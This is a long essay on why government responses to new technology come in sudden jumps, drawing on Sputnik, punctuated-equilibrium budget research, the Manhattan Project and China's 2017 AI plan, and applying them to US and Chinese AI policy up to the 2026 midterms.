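The Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, is a poorer fit. In Wolfensberger's account, the defence secretary began planning in December 1957 to put the military's space programmes under one new agency. The programmes already existed, as did complaints about competition between the services, but the plan to combine the programmes apparently came after the launch. The politics were easier because the Pentagon was reorganizing its own work and Eisenhower favoured a strong military role in space. ARPA began work in February 1958, months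 before Congress passed the law creating NASA. This suggests that an executive department can produce a solution quickly when that mostly means rearranging what it already controls.

The early budgets were small compared with later ones. ARPA started with about $520 million, but much of its space work soon moved to NASA. NACA spent $89 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1958, and NASA spent $145 million in the next one. By 1961 NASA was spending $744 million, or 0.9% of federal spending, although part of the growth came from projects and staff it took over from the military. In 1966 it spent $5.9 billion, or 4.4% of the federal budget. According to Distillations, that was more than the government spent on transportation, welfare or education.

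Most of that money followed President Kennedy's decision in 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon, a month after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space. The government had created the organization in response to Sputnik, but this second shock and a new president turned it into a crash programme.

The failed plans for the Atomic Energy Commission and a science department were also available in early 1958, addressed the same problem and had senators behind them. But Killian's plan had the president's support. It also relied on an agency with its own staff and laboratories, which let supporters promise a space programme that year.

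### Did the public panic?

Accounts of 1957 often describe a panicked public. Killian wrote that Sputnik caused a "crisis of confidence", and the physicist Edward Teller said the country had lost "a battle more important and greater than Pearl Harbor". Eisenhower also believed that the public was alarmed, but he could not understand why. He told his science advisers that the satellite was not going to drop on people's heads.

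Most of this evidence comes from politicians, scientists and newspapers, so it is a poor guide to how everybody else felt. doc.surf's *Sputnik crisis* reports that 279 *New York Times* articles mentioned the satellite between 6 and 31 October, or almost eleven a day. This shows that coverage was heavy, but the coverage may have caused public alarm as well as reflected it.

Some politicians saw an opportunity. Johnson began planning a public investigation on the night of the launch, according to an aide cited in *One Small Ball in the Air*. He could not yet have known how voters would react. Popular Science recounts that Charles Brewton, a Democratic congressional aide, thought the issue could "clobber the Republicans", bring great advances and make Johnson president. In private, officials were calmer than the press. DocsTeach, an educational site that publishes government records, describes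 an early White House meeting where officials were concerned about growing competition in high technology, not a great Soviet scientific advance.

If the public panicked first and politicians followed, Sputnik resembles the disasters that Birkland studied, and the event's features explain much of the response. In that case, a government would probably mobilize for AI only after something frightened the public. But if politicians and the press created most of the alarm, policy entrepreneurs explain more of the response, and the event mainly gave them an opportunity. A technical development that few voters understood could then be enough to trigger mobilization, provided that an ambitious senator with a committee saw a use for it.

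The second possibility also weakens Kingdon's claim that the streams are largely independent. Johnson was defining the problem while pursuing his own political advantage, so in his case the problem and politics streams were hard to separate.

The timing suggests that politicians did much to create the American response to Sputnik. McClure wrote his memo on the day of the launch and Johnson planned his inquiry that night, both before a public mood could have formed. They may still have correctly anticipated how people would respond, and they would have been less likely to succeed without years of fear about Soviet missiles. "Sputnik moment" has since become a stock phrase, which commentators applied to the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model in January 2025. The phrase tends to imply that the event alone produces the response.

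### The AI proposals US officials had by 2020

When Sputnik launched, American officials already had education bills and an aeronautics agency they could use. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) gives some idea of what they had prepared for AI before chatbots became widely popular. Schiff analysed 63 federal documents, published between January 2016 and December 2020, that the government had selected as key statements of AI strategy. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs, across about 2,300 pages, by the problems, solutions, events and indicators they mentioned.

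Schiff divided these into "traditional" items, such as economic growth, technical progress and military competition, and "transformative" ones, such as inequality, scandals and protests. Nearly 96% of the 274 references to focusing events were to traditional ones. Ten documents mentioned at least one transformative event, while 40 mentioned a traditional one. The documents included very few of the wrongful arrests, cases of biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes that had received wide press coverage. They also included almost no warnings from prominent figures such as Stephen Hawking.

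Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the dominant theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Officials often treated ethics as a way to make people trust AI enough to use it. The problem they raised most often was the risk of missing AI's benefits. Four kinds of solution made up 53% of the total: cooperation between government and industry, research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers.

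Schiff's explanation draws on Kingdon's tests for a viable proposal. Officials could imagine technical fixes for privacy or bias, but they saw no obvious way to write standards for broader social harms. Strict regulation or redistribution went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Schiff adds that agencies tended to turn broad ethical goals into tasks they already knew how to do.

The study is a limited test of the framework. Schiff labelled every paragraph himself, and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so hearings and lobbying were left out. He also defined focusing events much more loosely than Birkland did, including AI victories at games and ordinary technical advances. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how officials respond to a sudden harmful event. It is better evidence of the solutions they had available, which in 2020 would have helped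 a government speed up AI far more than restrain it.

Schiff later examined whether public attention on social media influenced Congress. Signé reports that public interest in AI tended to precede congressional interest, but only for AI's economic effects. Congress did not follow public discussion of ethics, even though its members were talking about ethics more. Officials seem to have been selective about which public concerns they took up.

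### Proposals waiting for a window

The stock of proposals is more varied now and includes drastic ones in both directions. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It recommended long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the project's supplies under defence procurement rules. The commission did not specify a budget or a lead agency. The Energy Department, which runs the Genesis Mission, could play the part NACA played in 1958, since it already has laboratories, staff and supercomputers.

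The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is at the opposite extreme. It would outlaw AI systems that far exceed human ability or have certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. That objection concerns feasibility, one of the tests a proposal must pass in the policy stream. Casar has since made a narrower ban, covering only AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This looks like a softening, though the narrower ban would still need a definition that courts and companies could apply.

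Between these two are proposals that would change less and are closer to ready. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, discusses several, including:

- a federal law that would override state rules on advanced AI, which the Trump administration wants and which had already failed as an addition to the annual defence bill;
- a national version of California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents;
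- child-safety bills, some of them already before congressional committees;
- measures to help workers whom AI displaces.

The state laws have an advantage over the drastic proposals because legislators have already negotiated the wording, companies have had to plan for compliance, and Congress could copy much of the text. A federal law overriding them would be simple to write but has strong opponents in both parties.

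Leicht expects both sides to use a tactic much like McClure's. Supporters of a federal override of state AI rules could attach it to a child-safety bill that Democrats would find hard to oppose. Advocates of stricter safety rules could argue for tests that detect whether a model deceives or flatters its users, which would protect children and also address a wider problem with advanced AI. Public concern about child safety could therefore help pass either kind of law.

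AI companies may be better placed than anyone to take advantage of a window. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who call large technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they operate in every stream. The companies can draw attention to one problem at the expense of another, offer their own products as the solution and pay for lobbying and research. Hill and Elliott had to wait for Sputnik, whereas a company with enough money and access can keep its proposal in front of officials constantly, though that does not guarantee that they will adopt it.

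### The 2026 midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 opened a scheduled policy window. Early that year, Leicht argued that Democrats had little reason to agree to an AI law before the elections, because they could campaign on the issue and expect better terms in the next Congress. After the elections, he predicted, fewer members of either party would be content to have done nothing about a technology that voters cared about. He expected the window to close when presidential candidates began to compete, probably in late 2027, because a candidate who wants to campaign on AI gains little from a compromise that settles the matter.

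Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. That supports the first part of the forecast, that waiting would be worthwhile. The wide margins also remove one of Leicht's worries, that a few defectors from a thin majority could block a deal. The elections do not show that voters demanded any particular AI policy. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests, but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

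In the two-stage model's terms, the elections have opened an agenda window more clearly than a decision window. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, so the sponsors of the superintelligence ban will have to reintroduce it. New committee chairs can then hold hearings on whatever they like. A law still needs President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a bipartisan bill, because a veto would be awkward for Vice President Vance's presidential hopes. That guess is less reassuring for a bill written mostly by Democrats. Trump can also act without Congress, as he did with the June 2026 order on testing, and could then more easily argue that a law is unnecessary.

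Leicht expected any law from this window to be a bundle of compromises, driven more by the wish to act than by the merits of any one idea. The available proposals support that expectation. The most developed ones would extend state rules or address specific harms, while an AGI crash programme and a ban on superintelligence both lack details that Congress would need. Killian showed in 1958 that a determined White House can fill such gaps in about a month. He had an agency to convert, a president who came to support him and a rival superpower that kept launching satellites.

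## Punctuated equilibrium and why government effort moves in jumps

Sputnik put space policy on the agenda within days. American policy on civilian nuclear power changed just as drastically in the 1960s and 1970s without a comparable shock. Baumgartner and Jones devote a chapter to this change in their 1993 book on punctuated equilibrium. Their 1991 proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, covers eight issues, including pesticides, smoking and child abuse, and aims to show how industries that look politically invincible can lose.

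### The rise and fall of a policy monopoly

A policy monopoly is a policy subsystem dominated by a single interest. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, it needs institutions with clear responsibility for the issue and a policy image that justifies leaving the issue to them. A policy image is a shared understanding of an issue that mixes facts with emotional appeals. The images that protect a monopoly are simple enough to explain to the public and appeal to a widely held value, such as progress.

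Nuclear power had this protection in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the technology and licensed the plants, and a single joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. People will usually leave reactors to engineers if they think reactors are beneficial and very complicated. Americans then associated nuclear power with economic growth and technical expertise, and believed that "atoms for peace" would make electricity "too cheap to meter".

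The image of nuclear power then changed as opponents drew attention to its dangers and the environmental damage it could do. By the mid-1970s, according to Baumgartner and Jones, Americans were as firmly convinced that it was risky and "somehow devious" as they had once been that it would be cheap. Reactors had always been both a source of electricity and a hazard, so opinion could change greatly even if the facts about them did not. Baumgartner and Jones argue that the public tends to focus on one image of an issue at a time, which helps explain why opinion can swing from one extreme to the other.

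The new image of nuclear power opened new venues for disputes about it. While nuclear power was seen as a matter of engineering, the Atomic Energy Commission was the obvious place to settle them. Once it was also seen as a matter of environmental protection, judges, state officials and other congressional committees could claim a say. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to take environmental damage into account when it licensed plants. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee three years later. Baumgartner and Jones called such a change "subsystem collapse" in a 1991 article. The passage quoted in *Subsystem collapse* defines it as a reorganization that lets interests unsupportive of an industry "intrude in the policy process in critical ways", and allows for degrees of collapse.

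After that, attention can attract more attention. A new venue gives critics another place to testify, their testimony produces news stories, and the stories give more politicians a reason to get involved. Baumgartner and colleagues call this positive feedback, because each change makes the next one larger or more likely. In quiet years negative feedback prevails and works like a thermostat, with small concessions to complaints reducing the pressure for change. The policy monopoly on nuclear power had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The agencies and rules created in periods of positive feedback usually outlast the public's interest, so policy becomes stable again without returning to what it was.

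Federal crime policy went through a similar spiral. The federal government played only a modest role in fighting crime until the late 1960s. Then press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it peaked together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was also rising, but Baumgartner and colleagues do not think anyone can say whether press, public or congressional attention drove the other two.

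Moving an issue to a wider venue does not guarantee that the outsiders win. Baumgartner and colleagues cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration policy in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which found that broadening the debate did not necessarily help immigrants. When immigrants' advocates won in national courts, their opponents could appeal to the European Union and weaken the victory.

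Attention can build a policy monopoly as well as destroy one. In what Baumgartner and Jones call a "wave of enthusiasm", officials and companies set up friendly institutions while the public is excited about a new technology. In a "wave of criticism", opponents take those institutions apart. Nuclear power went through both within about twenty years. For AI, a wave of enthusiasm could lead to a crash programme and a wave of criticism to binding restrictions.

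The nuclear case fits AI policy in the United States imperfectly because there is no single monopoly to bring down. AI has never had an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Commission, and many federal agencies and the state legislatures deal with it. The part about images fits better. Federal strategy documents up to 2020 mostly treated AI as a source of innovation, which made it a matter for science and commerce officials. When AI is seen as a weapon, security officials gain a claim to it, as happened with Claude Mythos in 2026.

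### Friction and the threshold

Jones and Baumgartner later developed a more general theory that does not depend on a policy monopoly. It starts with the information a government receives, such as crime figures, complaints and intelligence reports. A government that responded in proportion would make a small change when the news was slightly worse and a large one when it was much worse, but friction prevents this. Some of the friction is cognitive, because officials have to notice a problem, understand it and think of something to do. The rest is institutional, because a proposal then has to get past everyone with the power to block it.

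Social Security, the American public pension system, expanded in a jump. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, recount that Congress made only two very minor changes to the programme between 1939 and 1950. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both asked Congress to expand it, advisory commissions recommended reform, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would even have raised money for the war, since workers would have paid in long before they drew pensions. When Congress acted in August 1950, it raised benefits by 77% and covered many more people. Real spending, which had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year, grew by 25% in the next and 37% in the year after that.

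Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, turned this idea into a simulation. It is a stick-slip model, which works like an earthquake fault: two plates stay locked together while the strain builds, then slip all at once. In simplified notation, the government's response in a given year, *R*, follows one of two rules:

- *R* = *βS*, if *S* is greater than *C*
- *R* = *λβS*, if *S* is not greater than *C*

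*S* is the pressure to act, which combines this year's signal with whatever earlier years left unanswered. *C* is the threshold that friction creates. *λ* (lambda), a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the normal response that gets through when pressure is below the threshold. *β* (beta) magnifies or weakens every response. Pressure can also fall without any action, because an opposing signal cancels some of what has built up. Jones and Baumgartner call this the problem "blowing over".

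Suppose that a problem produces a signal of 1 every year, the threshold is 3, nothing gets through until pressure exceeds it, and *β* is 1. Pressure builds from 1 to 3 over the first three years, and the government does nothing. In the fourth year pressure reaches 4 and the government responds with 4. A government without friction would have responded with 1 every year. Both do the same amount over the four years, but the government with friction would look incapable of acting to anyone who watched only the first three years, and would seem to overreact to anyone who watched only the fourth, since the news that year was no worse than before.

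Jones and Baumgartner note that opponents ignore minor proposals and mobilize against major ones, but that a strong enough signal can start a bandwagon, in which politicians push for more than the signal calls for. The simulation leaves out bandwagons, so a real government might overshoot as well as catch up.

### Kurtosis and the unusual year

The model does not predict the year in which a government will act. It does predict how often changes of different sizes should occur, and researchers can check this with a statistic called kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen define it as

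*k* = [Σ(*x* − *μ*)⁴ / *n*] ÷ [Σ(*x* − *μ*)² / *n*]²

where *x* is each yearly change, *μ* is the average change and *n* is the number of changes. The top half raises each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, so a change ten times as far from the average counts ten thousand times as much. Dividing by the square of the variance removes the units. A normal curve, the familiar bell shape, has a kurtosis of 3. A distribution with a higher value is called leptokurtic, and it typically has a tall, narrow peak and fat tails: many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve allows.

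Take a programme whose budget changes 100 times. In 98 of those years it rises or falls by 2%, equally often in each direction. In one year it rises by 30% and in another it falls by 30%. The average change is zero, and the rest of the calculation is short:

- The average squared change is (98 × 2² + 2 × 30²) / 100 = 21.92.
- The average fourth power is (98 × 2⁴ + 2 × 30⁴) / 100 = 16,215.68.
- Kurtosis is 16,215.68 / 21.92² ≈ 34.

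A forecaster who predicted a change of about 2% every year would be right in 98 years out of 100, but the other two account for 82% of the variance. Someone who studied ten of the years, picked at random, would have about an 81% chance of missing both, and would then probably conclude that the budget never moved much.

These changes have a standard deviation of about 4.7%. If they followed a bell curve with that spread, a change of 30% or more in either direction would occur about once in seven billion years, but two occurred in a century. So although the usual year is a good guide to the next one, it doesn't show what could happen over a few decades.

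Kurtosis can be high even when jumps are rare. If one of the two big changes had been another 2% year, kurtosis would have risen to about 47, because the remaining jump would have been more exceptional. Kurtosis also does not depend on the order of events, so it cannot show whether two jumps came in consecutive years or fifty years apart.

### What the budgets show

Incrementalism can be tested by looking at how budget changes are distributed. If each year's budget is last year's plus many small, independent adjustments, the changes should form a bell curve. This follows from the central limit theorem: the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution as long as none of them dominates, and each influence can have almost any distribution. Wars and financial crises do not follow a bell curve, but a government that weighed them sensibly alongside other influences would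 still produce budget changes that roughly did.

Jones and Baumgartner ran simulations to show what goes wrong when a government doesn't do this. In one, officials weight five indicators equally, while in another they give one of the five 80% of the weight. Jones and Baumgartner also simulated friction by cubing each signal, which shrinks weak signals and enlarges strong ones (0.5 becomes 0.125, and 3 becomes 27).

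| Simulated government | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Weighs five indicators equally | 2.94 |
| Gives one of the five 80% of the weight | 5.65 |
| Receives normally distributed signals, with one layer of friction | 36.3 |
| Receives the same signals, with two layers of friction | 977 |

The exact numbers depend on arbitrary choices, such as cubing instead of squaring, but fixation alone makes the changes more uneven, and friction makes them far more so. The stick-slip model showed the same pattern over a million simulated years. Its kurtosis was 3 when every signal got through at full strength and climbed steeply as the threshold rose.

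The real data come from US budget authority, the amounts that Congress allows agencies to commit. Budget authority records decisions better than spending does, because agencies may spend the money years later. The researchers used 60 of the 76 federal budget categories at this level, leaving out 16 that were mainly financial. Changes in the 60 categories from 1947 to 2003 had the peak and tails that friction should produce. The typical programme grew by about 4% a year, but the largest increases were so extreme that the standard deviation of all the changes was 343 percentage points. The peak was taller and the tails fatter than in the stick-slip simulation. Jones and Baumgartner attribute the difference to bandwagons and the limits of officials' attention, which the simulation omits.

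In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared seven democracies in Europe and North America and concluded that budget changes in all of them follow a power law. Under a power law, doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same number, so very large changes become rare much more slowly than under a bell curve. How quickly they become rare varies with a country's formal institutions. The researchers think the power law probably comes from how people and organizations process information.

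The evidence for a power law is weaker than the evidence for fat tails. Researchers often look for a power law by plotting sizes against frequencies on logarithmic scales and checking for a straight line. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom had worked on the "general empirical law", warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that such plots can mislead. The finding of fat tails has held up well. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* reports that removing potentially misleading series from the US federal budget data changed the overall shape of the distribution little.

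Researchers can better test whether friction causes the jumps by comparing stages of policymaking with different amounts of it, since budget data alone cannot establish the cause. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen assembled 15 datasets with 305,486 observations, including news coverage, congressional hearings, laws, budgets, elections and stock prices. Every dataset had a kurtosis above that of a normal distribution, and kurtosis was higher where decisions were harder to make. Laws, for example, were more punctuated than hearings.

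Party polarization is another source of friction. *Measuring the Stasis* uses federal budgets and laws to argue that polarization in Congress has made the quiet periods longer and the punctuations less frequent. If this applies to AI, the small number of federal AI laws so far is only weak evidence that Congress will stay passive. A long delay is equally consistent with pressure building up and with a problem that will fade, and the model offers no way to tell the two apart in advance.

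### Authoritarian governments

Authoritarian leaders need fewer people's consent to act, which may reduce friction. Some American evidence supports this, as Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study by Breunig and Koske that found smaller budget punctuations in US states with stronger governors. But censorship makes it harder for leaders to learn that something is wrong. Local officials may hide bad news, and citizens who cannot protest or vote have few ways to report it, so problems can grow until nobody can ignore them.

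Earlier studies suggest that the lack of information matters more. Shafi and Mallinson's *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context* (2023) reviews research on Hong Kong, Brazil, Turkey, Russia and several other places, and reports that autocracies have had more large policy shifts than open systems. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Chan, which found that administrative changes in Hong Kong also came in bursts. Weible reports that researchers have found the familiar budget pattern in about two dozen countries, including mainland China, though that alone does not show that China's budgets are more punctuated than a democracy's.

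The difference between democracies and autocracies may be small. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found only a modest fall in budget kurtosis after Brazil became a democracy. They attribute the fall to a democratic government's better information and wider range of priorities. Shafi and Mallinson compared the COVID-19 policies of 166 countries over three years and found that autocracies were only very slightly more punctuated than democracies. In both, policy moved through cycles of stability and sudden change that lasted months or even weeks. Shafi and Mallinson suspect that the pandemic was too visible for any government to suppress information about it.

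This suggests that China's response to AI could depend on where the information comes from. An American company's new model is public knowledge within hours, so censorship at home would not delay Beijing's reaction to it. China's leaders can also start a large programme without a public alarm, as they did with the national AI plan of 2017. But if an AI system caused accidents or job losses inside China that local officials preferred to hide, the leadership might do little for a long time and then impose sweeping restrictions. China could therefore be quicker to accelerate AI than to restrain it. This is an extrapolation from budgets and pandemic rules, and China's leaders may watch AI more closely than most issues.

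### Does the theory explain anything?

Shockley (2017), in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, argues that punctuated equilibrium describes how policy changes without explaining why. Baumgartner and Jones borrowed the idea from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who proposed in 1972 that species change little for long periods and that new ones appear abruptly. Gould insisted that this described a pattern in the fossil record and involved no new mechanism of evolution. Shockley thinks the same is true of the political version, because the mechanisms that Baumgartner and Jones add, such as bandwagons and shifts of attention, can explain the rhythm of change but have nothing to do with the content of any particular policy.

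Punctuated equilibrium theory is hard to refute with a single case, because specialists can disagree about whether the case was a punctuation, as they did about tobacco. In 1998 the attorneys general of 46 states signed a settlement with the tobacco industry. Michael Givel examined state policy from 1990 to 2003 and concluded that no real punctuation had occurred, because the industry still got most of what it wanted. Robert Wood thought the settlement was a punctuation, since it brought in new regulation and changed tobacco's image. Jeffrey Worsham agreed with Wood after studying 1945 to 2004, when tobacco came to be seen as a health hazard rather than an ordinary industry.

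Prindle made a related objection in 2012, calling punctuated equilibrium "a mechanical model, foreign to any sort of agency" (quoted in Shockley). People in politics argue, choose and attach meaning to things, and Prindle complained that Baumgartner and Jones had never directly addressed how those choices produce mechanical outcomes.

The friction theory partly answers Shockley's criticism. It makes the causal claim that policy changes more unevenly when decisions are harder to make, and the comparison of hearings, laws and budgets could have contradicted that claim. Shockley also asks for too much in saying that a true causal theory must link policy change to objective needs. One of the theory's main findings is that this link is loose. For a decade, for example, Congress ignored good reasons to expand Social Security, then acted on them all at once.

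Baumgartner and colleagues concede much of the rest. They accept that accurate predictions are possible only for the system as a whole, and that researchers can forecast a particular policy only if they avoid periods of positive feedback or already know which campaigns succeeded. Shockley's remedy is to treat policy entrepreneurs as the cause of punctuations, much as economists such as Joseph Schumpeter treated business entrepreneurs as the cause of economic growth. That would also answer Prindle's objection, and it fits the education act of 1958, for which McClure and Hill supplied the argument that got an old bill passed. But it would not make forecasting easier, because nobody knows in advance which entrepreneur will succeed.

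The budget studies' measurements are also open to doubt. The studies pool programmes of very different kinds, because no single programme has a long enough history, and pooling can create fat tails by itself. If half of all programmes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2% and the other half followed one with a standard deviation of 20%, the pooled data would have a kurtosis of about 5.9, even though each programme followed its own bell curve. The robustness test removed suspicious series, which reduces this worry but does not fully settle it.

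For AI, a more serious limitation is that spending is a poor measure of government efforts to restrain the technology. A crash programme would show up in the budget as a huge increase, but a law banning the training of advanced models might cost the government almost nothing and so would not show up in a study of spending. The data on laws help somewhat, but a ban and a minor amendment each count as one law.

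### Jumps in technology and jumps in policy

Some writers now apply "punctuated equilibrium" to AI itself, dividing its history into long periods when one approach dominated and short ones when a breakthrough, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, made the old approach obsolete. This may describe the technology fairly, but it concerns how researchers, companies and markets behave, so it is not evidence that governments will act suddenly.

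In the friction model, a technical advance is part of the signal, and a government's action is the response. The two can follow completely different patterns over time. In the worked example of the threshold, the signal was the same every year, but the response came as a single jump. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to a sandpile, where grains dropped slowly and steadily produce landslides, some of them enormous. Steady progress in AI could likewise lead to an abrupt change in policy, and people looking for the cause might wrongly credit whatever model had come out that month.

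Conversely, a large change in the world can have surprisingly little effect on policy if officials see it through an old image or if opponents can block a response. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research by co-author James True, which found that domestic politics influenced American defence spending more than the dissolution of the Soviet Union did. A breakthrough in AI could likewise leave AI policy almost unchanged.

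## Mobilization without a public shock

A government's response can jump without a dramatic event, but in the American cases so far the pressure built in public, through hearings, press coverage and campaigns. But the president and about half a dozen others secretly made the decisions that led to the atomic bomb, and most members of Congress learned what they had been funding only when the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. If a few officials can commit a country to a crash programme on their own, the same could happen with AI before outsiders noticed.

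### The Manhattan Project

The science behind the bomb was public at first, but no popular demand for an atomic programme followed. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists around the world soon knew about it. In May 1940 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on the energy in uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily.

The pressure came from refugee scientists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. They warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, delivered the letter on 11 October, about six weeks after war broke out in Europe.

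Szilard and Einstein made modest requests in their letter to Roosevelt. They suggested that he appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find money, partly from private donors. They thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to arrive by ship. Roosevelt set up a small committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards, and its first grant was $6,000. The president now knew about the problem, but nobody had a workable solution.

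Scientists in Britain gave officials a definite proposal for an atomic bomb, with a cost and a date. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 might need only about a pound of it. The British government formed the MAUD Committee to check the idea. By July 1941 the committee had concluded that about 25 pounds would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a suitable factory would cost about £5 million, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

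The MAUD findings nearly went unused in Washington because Briggs locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, discovered this when he visited the United States in August 1941, and he began lobbying American colleagues himself.

Vannevar Bush had the access to the president that Szilard and Oliphant lacked. He ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Roosevelt had created by executive order in June 1941. By October, 78% of the country's leading physicists were involved in the office's work, according to *A New Endless Frontier*, a history by a think tank that studies technological competition (SCSP, 2026). The office could start new research quickly because it contracted with universities and companies instead of building its own laboratories.

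On 9 October 1941, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but to come back before starting construction. He limited policy discussion to six people: himself, Wallace, Bush, Bush's deputy James Conant, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. He also said the money could come from a special source, which spared Bush a request to Congress.

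### What the war contributed

The October decision committed the president's authority and many of the country's best physicists, but little money. By November the government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium research. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved the production plants, initially estimated to cost $85 million, and the Army took over the programme that year. The final cost was about $2 billion, and the workforce peaked at about 125,000. The definition of mobilization used for AI requires a large commitment, so by that definition the Manhattan Project arguably began after Pearl Harbor.

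The war in Europe had already created much of the urgency that a focusing event might have created. Bush persuaded Roosevelt to set up his first research committee in June 1940, as France was falling to Germany. By October 1941, American warships had orders to attack German submarines in the waters they patrolled. A president who faced no likely enemy would probably have asked more questions about an atomic bomb that nobody had shown could work.

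Pearl Harbor then removed most of the remaining obstacles. Congress voted enormous sums for the Army without asking what each item was for, and officials hid the bomb's cost in larger accounts. They told a few congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, when the programme needed more money than they could easily hide. Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war production, agreed not to investigate the project's factories. A peacetime president could have ordered the research, but would have struggled to conceal $2 billion in spending.

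The Manhattan Project therefore shows that officials can run a crash programme without a public event *about the technology itself*. It is weaker evidence that they can do so without any public emergency.

### Which parts of the theories survive

Kingdon's account fits the secret atomic bomb programme fairly well. The problem, the solution and the politics still had to come together. The Einstein letter achieved little because it came without a solution, and the MAUD findings achieved little until Bush took them to Roosevelt, the one person who could approve a programme. Szilard, Oliphant and Bush were all policy entrepreneurs, but Bush also had an office and a budget. Kingdon also observed that events hold attention when they confirm an existing worry, which applies here because Roosevelt already feared Germany.

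The politics stream shrank drastically. National mood affected how far Roosevelt could go against Germany, but no voter or lobby had a view on separating uranium. The softening up for the proposal took place among a small number of cleared scientists. This saved time in some ways and lost it in others. Briggs held up the findings by putting them in a safe, which he could not have done in an open debate.

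Birkland's theory applies much less, because it requires officials and the public to learn of an event at almost the same time, and officials learned of the MAUD findings years before the public did. The bomb doesn't refute the theory, which was meant to explain public agendas. It does fit the part of his definition that includes potential harm, since no atomic weapon had yet harmed anyone and the possibility was enough to prompt mobilization.

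Germany, the rival the Americans feared, also turned out to be far behind. German officials decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb, but the Americans did not know this until late in the war. Because both governments kept their work secret, each had to guess at the other's progress, and the Americans overestimated Germany's.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

A small group of officials and advisers wrote China's national AI plan, and no crisis forced them to. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion. It gave no budget to match this output target, though local governments soon announced large funds of their own.

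Many people trace the Chinese State Council's AI plan to the victories of AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind. Go has been played in China for more than two thousand years. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in all three of their games. The State Council issued its plan about six weeks later.

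In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment" and wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched the first one. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI used the same comparison when they spoke to the *New York Times* in July 2017. Their account is stronger evidence than the timing because they had some contact with the officials involved.

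Yet Chinese planning for AI began before either match. Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015. That July the State Council named AI as one of 11 priority areas in its "Internet Plus" programme, and around the end of the year the Chinese Academy of Engineering began to study a national strategy for what it called AI 2.0. Four government agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, too soon after Lee Sedol's defeat for the match to have inspired all of it. In October 2016 the Obama administration published two reports on AI strategy, which gave Chinese planners another reason to think that a rival was organizing. Chinese officials added AI to a list of national science megaprojects in February 2017, three months before Ke Jie played.

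The match against Ke Jie therefore came too late to explain the plan. The match against Lee Sedol could have helped raise AI from a topic within internet policy to a national strategy backed by the State Council. Advisers already had proposals, and a vivid foreign success made senior officials more willing to read them. It is hard to say how much more willing, because China's leaders do not publish their deliberations.

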